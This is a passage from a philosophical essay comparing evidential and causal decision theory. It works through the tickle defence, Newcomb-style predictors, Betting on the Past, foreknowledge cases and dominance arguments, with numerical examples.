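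A defender of EDT can reply that Solomon already feels how tempted he is and how little he cares about justice, and that sending for the woman would give him no further evidence about his charisma. This is plausible if charisma affects a king's choice by changing what he wants. But perhaps all kings feel the same temptation, and charisma gives some of them the resolve to resist it. Solomon would then find out whether he has that resolve only when he acts, so according to EDT he should leave the woman alone.

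Eells tried to cover every such case by arguing that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. Her beliefs and desires therefore play the part of the tickle, and Eells called her knowledge of them a metatickle. In Jeffrey's version, people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, and by then the act they are about to perform gives them no new evidence.

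### People who don't know themselves that well

Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing oneself. But people who can't quite tell how strong their desires are can still face a conflict case, and we also want to know what is rational for them.

The bath example shows how much self-knowledge the defence needs. Suppose the woman is 99% sure that she has the urge. People without the urge seldom bathe, so bathing would make her slightly more sure that she has it, and staying dry would make her less sure. Her credence in the gene would be about 0.898 if she bathed and 0.869 if she didn't. The gap is only 0.029, but EDT recommends the bath whenever the gap is above 0.01. She would have to be about 99.7% sure of her urge before EDT recommended staying dry, and few people know their own motives that well.

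Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter objected in 1983 that some agents don't reflect on their desires at all. Two women might both feel the urge and have the same beliefs about baths, genes and disease. One has thought about her urge, and EDT tells her not to bathe. The other hasn't thought about hers, so she uses the population's figures, and EDT tells her to bathe. It is hard to see why only the unreflective woman should take the cold bath.

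EDT's defenders can answer that the second woman is ignoring evidence she could easily get. Joyce, though a causal decision theorist, argues that a fully rational choice requires the agent to have taken in all the information available to her. But this only gives the woman a reason to reflect. It doesn't settle what she should do if she has no time to reflect or is still unsure afterwards.

Paul Horwich raised a different problem, that a person may know exactly what she believes and wants without knowing how those attitudes will produce a choice. Susan might be certain that she longs for a cigarette and dreads cancer, and still be unable to predict whether she will smoke. If the lesion affects how her beliefs and desires lead to a choice, then smoking is evidence of the lesion even when she knows all her desires.

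Neal's doubt is more basic: he finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that nearly everyone thinks Susan should smoke because they see that smoking won't hurt her, not because they have checked what her craving already reveals. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, says that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, or at least not one that could help us choose between the theories. This seems right. The defence shows that EDT gives acceptable advice in many cases that seemed to count against it, but can't show this for cases where the act is still evidence for the person deciding.

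### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that careful deliberation would end with the act and the state independent of each other. Skyrms modeled this process and found that it could get stuck before reaching independence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why this happens and proposes a solution.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time. Let p be the agent's credence that she will take both boxes, leaving aside whether people can have such credences while they deliberate. In Skyrms's model, p rises when taking both boxes has the higher evidential value and falls when taking one box does. The agent is also learning about her own attitudes, so the gap between P(million given one box) and P(million given both boxes) closes as she becomes certain of what she will do. Under EDT,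 taking one box is better as long as this gap is above 0.001.

Suppose the gap is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), which is 0.8 when she is evenly undecided. From there she moves towards taking one box, so p falls and the gap shrinks. When p reaches about 0.0003, the gap is 0.001 and the two acts have equal value. If p fell any further, taking both boxes would look better and p would rise again. She therefore stays about 99.97% sure that she will take one box, without becoming certain. She would become certain of taking both only if she started more than 99.97% sure of it. CDT rules out taking one box altogether, so the two theories still disagree.

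Huttegger objects that Skyrms ties self-knowledge too closely to certainty about the act. Someone can know her own attitudes and still be undecided. It is also odd for her to stop deliberating because the acts seem equally good, when her choice could still be evidence about what is in the box. Huttegger therefore treats the two conditional credences as separate quantities that move towards each other throughout deliberation and stay equal once they meet. An agent who starts with credences of 0.9 and 0.1 may at first become more inclined to take one box. But the gap between the credences keeps closing, and once it is below 0.001 she becomes more inclined to take both boxes, until she is certain to do so. In the model, this outcome follows from almost any starting point.

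This removes Skyrms's obstacle only if deliberation uses up the evidence, and Huttegger doesn't think it always does. Deliberation may cycle without settling on a choice, and the predictor may know something about how the agent decides that she can't discover by reflection. Huttegger says an agent acts "with integrity" if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts as correct. In Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT agree for an agent who expects to act with integrity, but may conflict for one who suspects that hidden factors influence her.

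Huttegger calls that position peculiar but grants that it need not be irrational. It is surely the normal position for human beings. EDT can recommend taking both boxes even if some of the evidence remains, but in this example deliberation would have to reduce the gap from 0.8 to under 0.001. A person would need a lot of confidence in her self-knowledge to expect that.

Huttegger replies to Lewis that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, since its followers must weigh every relevant causal relationship. That is fair as a comparison of ideals, but it doesn't help an ordinary person who has followed EDT as well as she can and finds that her choice is still evidence.

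Another reply to Eells, *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, argues that EDT and CDT can disagree even if deliberation always removes the evidence. They must agree only when one act dominates. The paper's counterexample is about someone who badly wants popcorn. Suppose, for illustration, that popcorn is worth 10 to her and the walk to the stand has a disutility of 1. Her credence that there is any popcorn left is only 0.05, so the walk has a causal utility of −0.5. But a good predictor has stocked the stand if it expected her to come, so her credence in popcorn given that she goes is 0.9, and the walk has an evidential value of 8. As she follows EDT and becomes sure that she will go, her credence in popcorn rises to 0.9. Both theories then recommend the walk, although CDT recommended against it at first.

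### A lesion that affects the decision rule

Neal describes a smoking lesion that leaves no tickle. Everyone wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. Everyone also knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it, because a trial that randomly assigned people to smoke found no difference in cancer rates. Interviews show that smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires, so the remaining explanation is that they decide differently. The lesion inclines people towards a rule such as CDT, under which they should smoke, and people without it tend to follow a rule under which they should abstain.

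Susan's choice is evidence in this story because it shows which rule she uses, but her desire to smoke is not, since everyone has it. Under EDT, it seems she should now abstain.

Eells and Ahmed both considered and rejected the idea that the lesion makes people smoke by affecting which decision rule they follow. Ahmed objects that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. Those people would make the same choice under EDT and CDT, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of rule. Neal accepts this for the usual story, but describes a version in which everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells objects that a common cause could not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that this assumes people make no mistakes about decision theory, when the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many do. Someone can try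 hard to be rational and still end up with the wrong rule, and a lesion could make that more likely.

Neal admits that this story is far-fetched but thinks the usual one is nearly as implausible. A more serious limit is that Susan must not know in advance which rule she will use. If she already knew that she firmly followed EDT, she would have her good news before deciding. Abstaining would add nothing to it, so under EDT she should smoke. The conflict remains only for people who learn which rule they follow by seeing what they choose, which could include anyone still unsure which theory is right.

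### A predictor that someone could build

Philosophers who want a realistic conflict case usually choose a medical one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls realistic versions of Newcomb's problem "plentiful" and includes medical cases among its examples. But the tickle defence is strongest in medical cases. In 2018 José Luis Bermúdez argued that none of the real-life examples proposed so far was a true Newcomb problem, and challenged anyone who disagreed to describe one in full. The description would have to explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional credences that make EDT and CDT disagree.

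Neal's answer is a moderately accurate predictor with no unusual powers. It sorts people into categories and uses records of how often people in each category take one box. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These attributes need not influence the choice themselves. Height, for instance, might help the prediction only because it is correlated with sex. Groups of people differ at least slightly in almost everything they do, so it would be surprising if they all took one box equally often.

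Neal gives an example with two categories:

| | Share of population | Share who take one box | Chance of a "one box" forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 80% | 5% | 0.139 |
| Smaller category | 20% | 55% | 1 |

If the predictor forecast the more common choice in each category, it would be right about 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. That would already be enough for a conflict by Lewis's condition. Neal wants equal accuracy for both groups, so the predictor sometimes forecasts "one box" at random for people in the larger category. It is then right about 77% of each group.

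The predictor would have to be unscrupulous to collect the records. People behave differently when the money is real, so it would have to convince a large sample of them that it was accurate before it was, perhaps by bribing others to vouch for it. If it predicted their choices less accurately than it had claimed, it would claim a lower accuracy to new people, and repeat this until the claim was true. It could then run the real experiment. Neal also mentions an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which a simple rule, based on the answers to earlier questions, would have predicted about 70% of the choices. That figure is probably too high, because they found the rule by looking at the same 40 people, but it suggests that moderate accuracy is possible. Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating each participant's thoughts.

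Bermúdez's challenge also concerns what a participant should believe. Suppose you know everything in the table except which category you are in, perhaps because it depends on your brain volume. Your choice is evidence about your category. If you take one box, your credence that you are in the smaller category should be 0.11/0.15, or about 0.73. If you take both, it should be 0.09/0.85, or about 0.11. Your credence that the million is there is therefore 0.77 if you take one box and 0.23 if you take both. Taking one box has an evidential value of 770,000, compared with 231,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, as usual.

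If you also knew your category, the conflict would disappear. Someone in the larger category would have a credence of 0.139 that the million was in the box whatever she chose, because once she knew her category, her choice would be no further evidence about the contents. Neal criticises a story that Viger, Hefer and Viger tell to mock people who take both boxes, because its contestant knows her category. She is a philosophy graduate student, and the oracle has asked her only whether she is one. She can see that her fellow students all favour taking both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty.

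In a middle case, you know your category but not how people in it tend to choose, so your own choice is a sample of one from that category. Neal calculates how confident you should be in the forecast when the predictor is known to be 70% accurate and you have no opinion about how people in either of two categories choose. If the categories are equal in size, your credence that the forecast is right should be exactly 0.7. If the split is 80 to 20, it should be about 0.72 if you are in the larger category and 0.63 if you are in the smaller.

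Strong opinions about your own category can change this a lot. In one of Neal's examples, someone in the smaller category should have a credence of 0.769 that the forecast is right if she takes one box, but only 0.287 if she takes both. Neal doesn't count this as a proper Newcomb problem, because the two figures are so far from 0.7 and from each other, but it is still a conflict case. Her credence in the million is 0.769 if she takes one box and 0.713 if she takes both, so taking one box has an evidential value of 769,000 and taking both has 714,000.

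Your choice can be evidence of the prediction even if the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people do. Neal calls this the impersonal Newcomb problem. Suppose you know that either 70% or 30% of people take one box, and you think these equally likely. If you see yourself as typical and take one box, your credence that most people do so should rise from 0.5 to 0.7, and so should your credence that the million is there.

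Neal thinks the biggest problem for all these scenarios is participants' private knowledge of themselves. You might have had an unusual upbringing, or have just thought of a clever argument for taking both boxes that the predictor is very unlikely to have allowed for. Neal models this by supposing that you have a trait that only 20% of people share and the predictor doesn't use. With two equal categories and a 70% accurate predictor, your credence that the forecast is right should fall to about 0.56. Taking one box still has an evidential value of about 560,000, compared with about 440,000 for taking both.

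Eells could reply that participants also feel themselves leaning towards one choice or the other, and that this inclination is the tickle. If a participant's category affected only her first inclination, and she had noticed that inclination, her final choice would give her no further evidence about the category. This reply isn't ruled out just because Neal's predictor bases its forecasts on what people finally do. For the reply to fail, she must also believe that her category influences her choice in ways she can't detect beforehand. That belief is reasonable when the forecast depends on brain volume and dozens of other details. The undetected influence can be very small, and EDT still recommends taking one box if it leaves a gap of more than 0.001 between her two credences in the million.

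## Whether a free choice can be evidence about the past

If the woman deciding about a cold bath treats her choice as a symptom of her genes, she needs some idea, while she is still making up her mind, of how likely she is to bathe. Some philosophers think that nobody who is really deliberating about a choice can have any idea of how likely they are to make it.

### Predicting what you are about to decide

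Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this to mean that someone who is deliberating has no degree of belief at all about which act she will perform. EDT's advice about the bath depends on P(gene given bath) being 0.74, which was calculated by dividing 0.37 by 0.5, her credence that she would bathe. If Levi is right, she has no such credence, so the 0.74 cannot be calculated and the theories do not conflict.

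The thesis is less of a problem for CDT, which requires only her credence that she has the gene. Joyce pointed out in 2002 that a causal decision theorist can do without credences about acts. Levi still rejected Joyce's theory because it allows an agent to have such credences.

Such credences are hard to measure. The usual method is to see what bets a person will accept, but offering the woman $50 if she bathes gives her a new reason to bathe, so her answer no longer shows how likely she thought it was before. The encyclopedia compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. But the liquid had a temperature before it was measured, and the woman may likewise have had a credence before she was offered the bet.

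People also often seem to predict their own choices. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes someone who cares more about an important meeting than about staying in bed, but knows that he will stay in bed anyway. It would be a poor excuse to say that he has no reason to get up because he will miss the meeting. He knows that he will miss it only because he knows that he will stay in bed, and he would lose that knowledge by getting up. So Levi has a point that a person shouldn't treat a prediction of her own act as settled while she is deliberating, but it doesn't follow that she can't make one.

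Joyce's fuller reply, from 2007, is a principle of evidential autonomy, on which someone who regards herself as free need not match her credence about her own act to the evidence she had beforehand. Suppose the woman has bathed on half of past occasions and now resolves to bathe. Her resolution is itself evidence that she will, so she can reasonably become 90% sure of it despite her record.

She doesn't have the same freedom in her beliefs about her genes. If her credence in bathing rises to 0.9 and her conditional credences stay the same, her credence in the gene rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692. The causal utilities are then 68.2 for bathing and 69.2 for staying dry, while the evidential values are still 73 and 26. Joyce's principle is a good answer to Levi, but it leaves the conflict between the causal and evidential rankings as large as before.

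Other philosophers try to remove the conflict by treating a free choice as an intervention from outside the ordinary causal order. Christopher Hitchcock recommends that an agent pretend that nothing causes her act. If the woman does so, she no longer treats the bath as evidence about her genes, so her credence in the gene stays at 0.5 and EDT gives the same figures as CDT, 49 and 50. Gallow rejects this view of free choice, arguing that the past influences free choices and makes them predictable. The pretence is also hard to reconcile with what the woman knows, since the bathers in her statistics chose freely too and 74% of them had the gene.

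### When a correlation survives free choice

Huw Price also thinks that an agent sees her own act differently from an observer, but he uses this to explain what causation is. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he imagines an expert who advises agents on their conditional credences. On his account, an outcome depends causally on an act if the expert would tell someone deciding whether to perform the act that it makes a difference to how likely the outcome is. Causal beliefs are then by definition beliefs about the credences that EDT uses, so EDT and causal decision theory can't disagree.

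This doesn't mean that the woman can give herself the gene. Price thinks that in medical cases an agent who treats her choice as evidence makes a mistake about probability. To separate these cases from Newcomb's problem, Price asks what would happen if chance decided which decision rule people followed. If a lottery picked a hundred people and made them bathe because bathing is evidence of the gene, about 50 of them would have it, as in any other hundred, and the bath would only give them a chill. But if a lottery made people take one box, and the predictor could still tell what they would do, they would still find the million. Because the correlation survives the lottery in this case, Price counts the contents of the box as causally dependent on the choice. Both theories then recommend taking one box.

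The lottery test gives a less expected result for Neal's predictor, which sorted people by features such as height and brain volume. A lottery wouldn't change these features, so people assigned to take one box would find the million about 31% of the time (0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 1), and so would people assigned to take both. By this test a participant should take both boxes, although the evidential values were 770,000 for one and 231,000 for both. An obvious objection is that no lottery chose her rule, so she still learns something from her choice if she suspects that her brain volume influences how she decides. Price replies to such worries by appealing to the agent's special point of view, which again relies on Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction.

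Price's view also allows an act to influence the past. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, defend this with an example Michael Dummett published in 1954. A man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope doesn't contain a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. If each "Click!" costs him twopence, this is a conflict case, because the bill is already in the envelope or it isn't, and keeping quiet saves twopence either way. Dummett at first called the connection "quasi-causal", since causes don't come after their effects, but by 1964 he was writing about backward causation.

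Price and Liu use the example to pose a dilemma for causal decision theorists, who must explain why "Click!" doesn't cause the absence of a bill. If they say that causes can't come after their effects, we can ask why someone who wants fewer bills should care about the order of events. If they say that an act causes any outcome that it is rational to pursue by doing it, they can't appeal to causation to decide what is rational.

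The view is hard to accept because it makes causation relative to the standpoint of someone deciding. Price replies that there were causes before there were agents, just as there were chances before anyone had credences, but that we can't say what either is without mentioning people who act or believe. The view also implies that taking one box today helped put a million dollars in it yesterday, which is even harder to accept when the predictor's data already explain the deposit. Joyce answers that a Newcomb problem by definition involves an agent who believes that she can't affect the prediction. Price regards this as a question of terminology, and would let causal decision theorists keep the word "cause" as long as they admit that rational choice doesn't always follow what they call causation.

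That concession brings back the old disagreement. Causal decision theorists say that someone who took one box and found the million would have had the million and another thousand had they taken both boxes. Price says that they would have found the million's box empty. Causal decision theorists also answer the dilemma by saying that there is no point in spending twopence on an act that changes nothing else you care about. Price and Liu won't accept that as an independent argument, but neither is their own claim that the twopence is well spent.

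### Betting on the Past

In Newcomb's problem the link between the act and the past depends on a predictor's skill. Arif Ahmed devised cases in which the laws of nature guarantee it. You are certain that the laws are deterministic, which means that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, settles everything that happens later. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world yesterday was such as to make you take Bet 2, given the actual laws. The bets pay as follows:

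| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

P is about yesterday, which you can't influence. If p is your credence in P, then U(Bet 1) = 11p − 1 and U(Bet 2) = 11p − 10, so under CDT, Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But P is true if and only if you take Bet 2, so everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 gains $1.

Hedden's similar bets on Q concerned whatever laws there turned out to be, so a tiny violation of the actual laws could make Q false. P refers to the actual laws by name, so its truth depends only on the past. CDT's advice here therefore doesn't depend on what you expect to do.

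In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should take Bet 2, and this seems right. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem at least gets the extra thousand, but someone who takes Bet 1 never collects the $10, because any past that would make Bet 1 pay also prevents them from taking it.

A causal decision theorist might answer that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. CDT then recommends Bet 2. It also gives the right answer in Ahmed's companion case, Betting on the Laws, where you must affirm or deny a deterministic system of laws, L, that you are confident is true, and you care only about saying something true. On Lewis's view, by contrast, a different choice would have involved a tiny violation of the laws, so if you had denied L, it would have been false and your denial correct.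 Denying L would therefore be correct whenever affirming it would be, and CDT never recommends affirming L over denying it.

But Kment constructs another bet to challenge the view that the past would have been different if you had chosen differently. The proposition is now that the laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's actual state together determine that you take Bet 2. If the laws would have been the same whatever you did, this proposition doesn't depend on your choice, so CDT recommends Bet 1 again.

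In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz shows that counting only an act's causal consequences doesn't help either. Frank knows that L is true. Tim will believe whatever Frank says about L, and Frank wants Tim's belief to be true. On Lewis's account, if Frank had denied L, L would have been false, and Tim would have had a true belief because of what Frank said. So Frank should deny L even if only causal consequences count.

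### Whether outside facts determine the act

Kment thinks that an agent should hold fixed every fact her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws, and assess each act on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. If Bet 1 is possible, P is false and the bet is worth −$1. If Bet 2 is possible, P is true and the bet is worth $1.

When the agent is certain that the outside facts leave every act open, the second assumption adds nothing, and Kment's theory agrees with CDT. When she is certain that they determine her act, assuming that an act is possible is the same as assuming that she performs it, and the theory agrees with EDT. If she is unsure, the score of an act A is a weighted average:

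P(determined given A possible) × V(A given determined) + P(not determined given A possible) × U(A given not determined)

This looks like an even compromise, but in standard conflict cases it is very close to EDT. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and suppose that you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, whether or not outside facts determine your choice. EDT's values are 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, and CDT's are 500,000 and 501,000. Let d be your credence that outside facts determine your choice. For each act, the weight on EDT's value is then d/(2 − d), and taking one box scores higher when

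979,000 × d > 1,000 × (2 − 2d)

which is true when d is above about 0.002. Someone who is 99% sure that nothing determines her choice should therefore take one box. For the cold bath the threshold is 2/49, or about 4%. Unless the woman is more than about 96% sure that nothing determines her choice, or already knows enough about herself to screen off the bath, Kment's theory recommends that she get into the cold water.

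The values that Kment's theory assigns to your choices can also change suddenly. If you are certain that outside facts make one choice 99.99% probable without determining it, the theory gives CDT's figures, and it continues to do so as the probability gets closer to 100%. Once you are certain that the facts determine your choice, it gives EDT's figures. Kment replies that the relevant credences change just as suddenly, because the assumption that an act is possible is no evidence about the million until only one act is possible, when it becomes strong evidence. This explains the jump but doesn't make it much easier to believe that such a small difference should matter so much.

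Kment accepts a stranger result in a version of Betting on the Laws. Your credences are:

| | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and makes you deny L | 0.6 |
| L is true and makes you affirm L | 0.1 |
| L is false, and nothing determines your choice | 0.3 |

In the last case, the chance that you affirm L is 1/7. Given these figures, your choice is no evidence about L, and your credence in L is 0.7 whatever you do. But affirming L is possible only in the second and third cases, and given that one of them holds, the probability of L is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Denying L is possible only in the first and third, and given one of those, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. So on Kment's theory, you should deny a claim that you think is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But EDT's advice to affirm L is surely better, since people in your position who affirmed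 L would be right 70% of the time, and people who denied it only 30%.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson proposed a smaller repair to CDT, which ignores an outcome of an act if you are certain that reaching it would violate the actual laws of nature. This excludes outcomes in which you win Bet 1 or lose Bet 2. Kment's counterexample adds a coin, tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. You can win or lose either bet without violating the laws, so the repair excludes no outcomes and CDT still recommends Bet 1. But people who take Bet 1 win 40% of the time, compared with 60% for those who take Bet 2.

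Joyce defends CDT by arguing that someone whose act the past and the laws determine isn't really facing a choice. An agent should therefore consider only the possibilities in which they leave her options open. Kment answers with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism true | Determinism false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true, and your choice is no evidence either way. Joyce's reasoning implies that you should ignore the first column and bet against determinism for the sake of a dollar, which seems like bad advice.

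### News from the future

The same questions arise if an agent has evidence about what will happen after she chooses. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events, such as knowledge gained from a time traveller's report. Lewis wrote in 1981 that such cases were "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". In a 1982 letter that Price quotes, Lewis suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might not apply to them.

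Gallow gives an example in which a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and a reliable oracle has told you that it will land tails. If the causal utility of betting depends only on the coin's chances, that utility is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25, so CDT recommends a bet that you know you will lose.

Gallow thinks the mistake is in how we work out what would happen. Suppose you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems you would have won if you had bet, even though the chance of heads was only 50%, because your betting wouldn't have affected the toss. Gallow concludes that we should hold fixed how the coin lands, as well as its chances. The bet then has a causal utility of −50, so CDT recommends declining it.

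Price gives a harder example. A bet on heads pays $100, a bet on tails pays $50, and you can decline to bet at no cost. The coin is fair, but a reliable informant tells you that when you bet, it lands tails 99% of the time. Heads is worth $50 and tails $25 if you go by the chances, but $1 and $49.50 if you go by the informant. Lewis thought that this kind of information should override chances when we form our credences. Price argues that CDT can't use the informant's information here, because it is conditional on an act, and so Lewis would have to bet on heads.

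Gallow's principle suggests an answer. If b is your credence that you will bet, your unconditional credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), assuming that the coin is equally likely to land either way when you don't bet. Betting on tails has the higher causal utility when that credence is above 2/3, which requires b to be above about 0.34. Since betting is free, you should be almost certain that you will bet, so CDT recommends tails too. This answer requires a credence about your own act, so anyone who accepts Levi's thesis can't use it.

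In other cases the oracle just takes over the predictor's role. You and your sister each have a wrapped present from Santa, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and the oracle says that whichever present you put it on will contain the toy. Under EDT, you should put the sticker on your own present if you want the toy. Under CDT, it doesn't matter where you put the sticker, because it won't change what is inside. If putting it on your own present cost a dollar, this would be an ordinary case of conflict between EDT and CDT. Gallow thinks we are tempted to pay because we confuse control over what to believe with control over what is true.

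The most difficult example is about a pauper who is going into battle. Armour would cost his life savings and raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%, and the oracle has told him that he will survive. Gallow values survival at 10 and the savings at 1. EDT recommends keeping the money, since surviving without armour is worth 11 and surviving with it is worth 10. Under CDT it depends on b, his credence that he will buy the armour:

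U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(don't buy) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

The 2 is what he could expect without armour if he is going to buy it. In that case the armour may be the reason the oracle's report is true, and without it he would have only a 10% chance of surviving. So he should buy the armour if he is more than 20% sure that he will buy it, and otherwise keep his money. Gallow considers it a defect in CDT that its advice can change with the agent's predictions about himself, but points out that this also happens in cases with only ordinary forecasts. This supports Gallow's claim that foreknowledge raises no new problem for CDT, as long as the theory holds fixed whatever the act doesn't influence. But it doesn't answer the objections people already had to CDT's advice in the older cases.

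### A predictor that cannot be wrong

Some people who would take both boxes from a fairly good predictor hesitate if it is certain to be right, because the choice then seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Those are the evidential values when R is 1. The gap between them is 999,000, compared with 799,000 when R is 0.9, but EDT recommends one box in both cases. The causal utility of taking both boxes is 1,000 higher in either case, so CDT still recommends both. Perfect accuracy therefore changes the evidential values but not what either theory recommends. Howard Sobel defended CDT's answer on the grounds that someone who takes one box from a perfect predictor is certain to get the million, but would still have done better by taking both.

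Betting on the Past weakens that defence. If the past and the laws guarantee that the forecast is correct, nobody can receive $1,001,000, just as nobody can win $10 on Bet 1. Kment therefore recommends taking one box from such a predictor. Kment's theory makes the right choice depend on whether outside facts determine what you choose. It recommends one box if you are sure that they do, even if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, and both boxes if you are sure that they don't, even if you are also sure that the forecast is correct. A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes when the forecast is guaranteed to be correct, but prefers Bet 2 to Bet 1, needs to explain why an impossible prize should count in the first decision but not the second.

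## The case for avoiding the harm

When the predictor in Newcomb's problem can be wrong, all four prizes are possible. The case for taking both boxes is that you get $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Likewise, the woman deciding about a cold bath would be 1 unit better off staying dry whether or not she has the gene.

### Dominance

Dominance reasoning can go wrong, as it did for the student who decided not to study. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays him $10. Not paying dominates paying, since it leaves her $10 better off whether or not the windshield breaks. But she should still pay, because her choice determines whether it breaks.

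Causal decision theorists therefore apply dominance only to states that the agent can't influence:

1. If one act does better than another in every state, and the agent knows that she can't influence which state holds, she shouldn't choose the worse act.
2. Taking both boxes does better than taking one whether or not the million is there, and you know that you can't influence whether it is there.
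3. So you shouldn't take only one box.

Defenders of EDT, often called evidentialists, accept this point about the boxes but reject the principle, because they require the states to be probabilistically rather than causally independent of the acts. Their requirement also explains why the moviegoer should pay, since her credence that the windshield will survive is much higher given that she pays. Everyday cases like hers can't show which restriction is right, because the two differ only where an act is evidence about something it doesn't influence, which is exactly where EDT and CDT disagree. So without further support, the argument does beg the question.

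Spencer and Wells appeal to what they call an act's actual value, the value of the outcome that would result if you did it. If the million is there, the actual values are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. If it isn't, they are 0 and 1,000. You don't know which pair is right, but you know that taking both has the higher actual value.

You can read off from a table which act would turn out better only because your choice has no influence on what is in the box. The moviegoer's choice does influence whether her windshield gets broken. If she refuses to pay and finds it broken, the actual value of paying is that of an intact windshield and $10 less, because the windshield would have been intact had she paid.

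An evidentialist can agree that taking both boxes would get you $1,000 more and still deny that this should decide your choice, because they think you should compare what you could expect given each act. But they then have to recommend an act that you know would turn out worse than the alternative, which is harder to accept than rejecting a technical principle about states.

Spencer and Wells would take both boxes, but they think the dominance principle is false. In their counterexample, a predictor has put $100 in either a white box or a black box, whichever it expected you not to choose. You press a button to receive the contents of one box, and pressing with your right hand earns you an extra $5. The predictor is correct for 90% of the people who use their right hand but only 50% of those who use their left.

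Using your right hand gets you $5 more whichever box you choose, and you can't influence where the money is, so using your left hand is a dominated choice. But people who use their right hand receive 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15 on average, and people who use their left hand receive 0.5 × $100 = $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand.

To keep the case for taking both boxes, Spencer and Wells replace the dominance principle with a narrower one. Roughly, you should choose an act if you can know that it has the highest actual value, and could still know this on the supposition that you choose it. Taking both boxes passes this test, but pressing any of the buttons doesn't, because you don't know where the money is. An evidentialist will ask why an average of $50 against $15 should matter here when similar averages don't matter in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells answer that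 everyone choosing a button has the same $105 in front of them, whereas people who take one box usually already have more money in front of them than people who take both.

### The informed friend

Nozick suggested imagining that the back of the closed box is open and that a friend can see into it. Your friend isn't allowed to speak, but wants you to get as much money as possible.

1. Whatever your friend sees, they would advise you to take both boxes.
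2. If you know that someone who shares your aims and has more information than you would advise the same act whatever they had learned, you should do it.
3. So you should take both boxes.

The evidentialist replies that you lack your friend's evidence. Someone who can see whether the million is there learns nothing about it from your choice. Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, argues that an agent faces different problems before and after she gets the information, so the rational act can differ too. Assuming that her change in evidence makes no difference would "beg the question against EDT".

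This reply is consistent, but it requires you to ignore what a better-informed friend would say. People often have good reason to do that, usually because they can't tell what the advice would be. Here you know exactly what your friend would advise, and you don't doubt their motives.

Neal tries to show that the evidentialist's position is irrational with a case in which Susan can buy a test for the lesion that affects people's decision rules. The result has no value to her in itself. Under CDT the test is a waste of money, because she should smoke whatever it shows. Neal thinks under EDT she should pay for the test and then smoke either way.

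Whether EDT recommends paying for the test depends on what paying would indicate. On the earlier figures, smoking is worth 1 and cancer is worth −10. Abstaining without a test has an evidential value of −2, because Susan's credence that she will get cancer is then 0.2. If taking the test leaves her credence at 0.5, testing and then smoking has a value of 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4, so EDT recommends refusing the test even if it is free.

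But followers of CDT wouldn't pay for the test, so paying might be as good a sign as abstaining. The value of testing and then smoking would then be 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1, minus the fee, and EDT would recommend paying up to 1 unit. Neal is therefore right only if paying is a good sign. Both recommendations are unattractive, because in one case Susan avoids free information about her health, and in the other she pays for information that won't change what she does.

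### Managing the news

Lewis's complaint about EDT was that it "commends the ostrich as rational", like the bird that supposedly hides its head to avoid seeing danger. The argument behind the complaint is roughly this:

1. It is irrational to pay for an act whose only benefit is better news about something you can't influence.
2. EDT sometimes recommends such acts.
3. So EDT sometimes recommends irrational acts.

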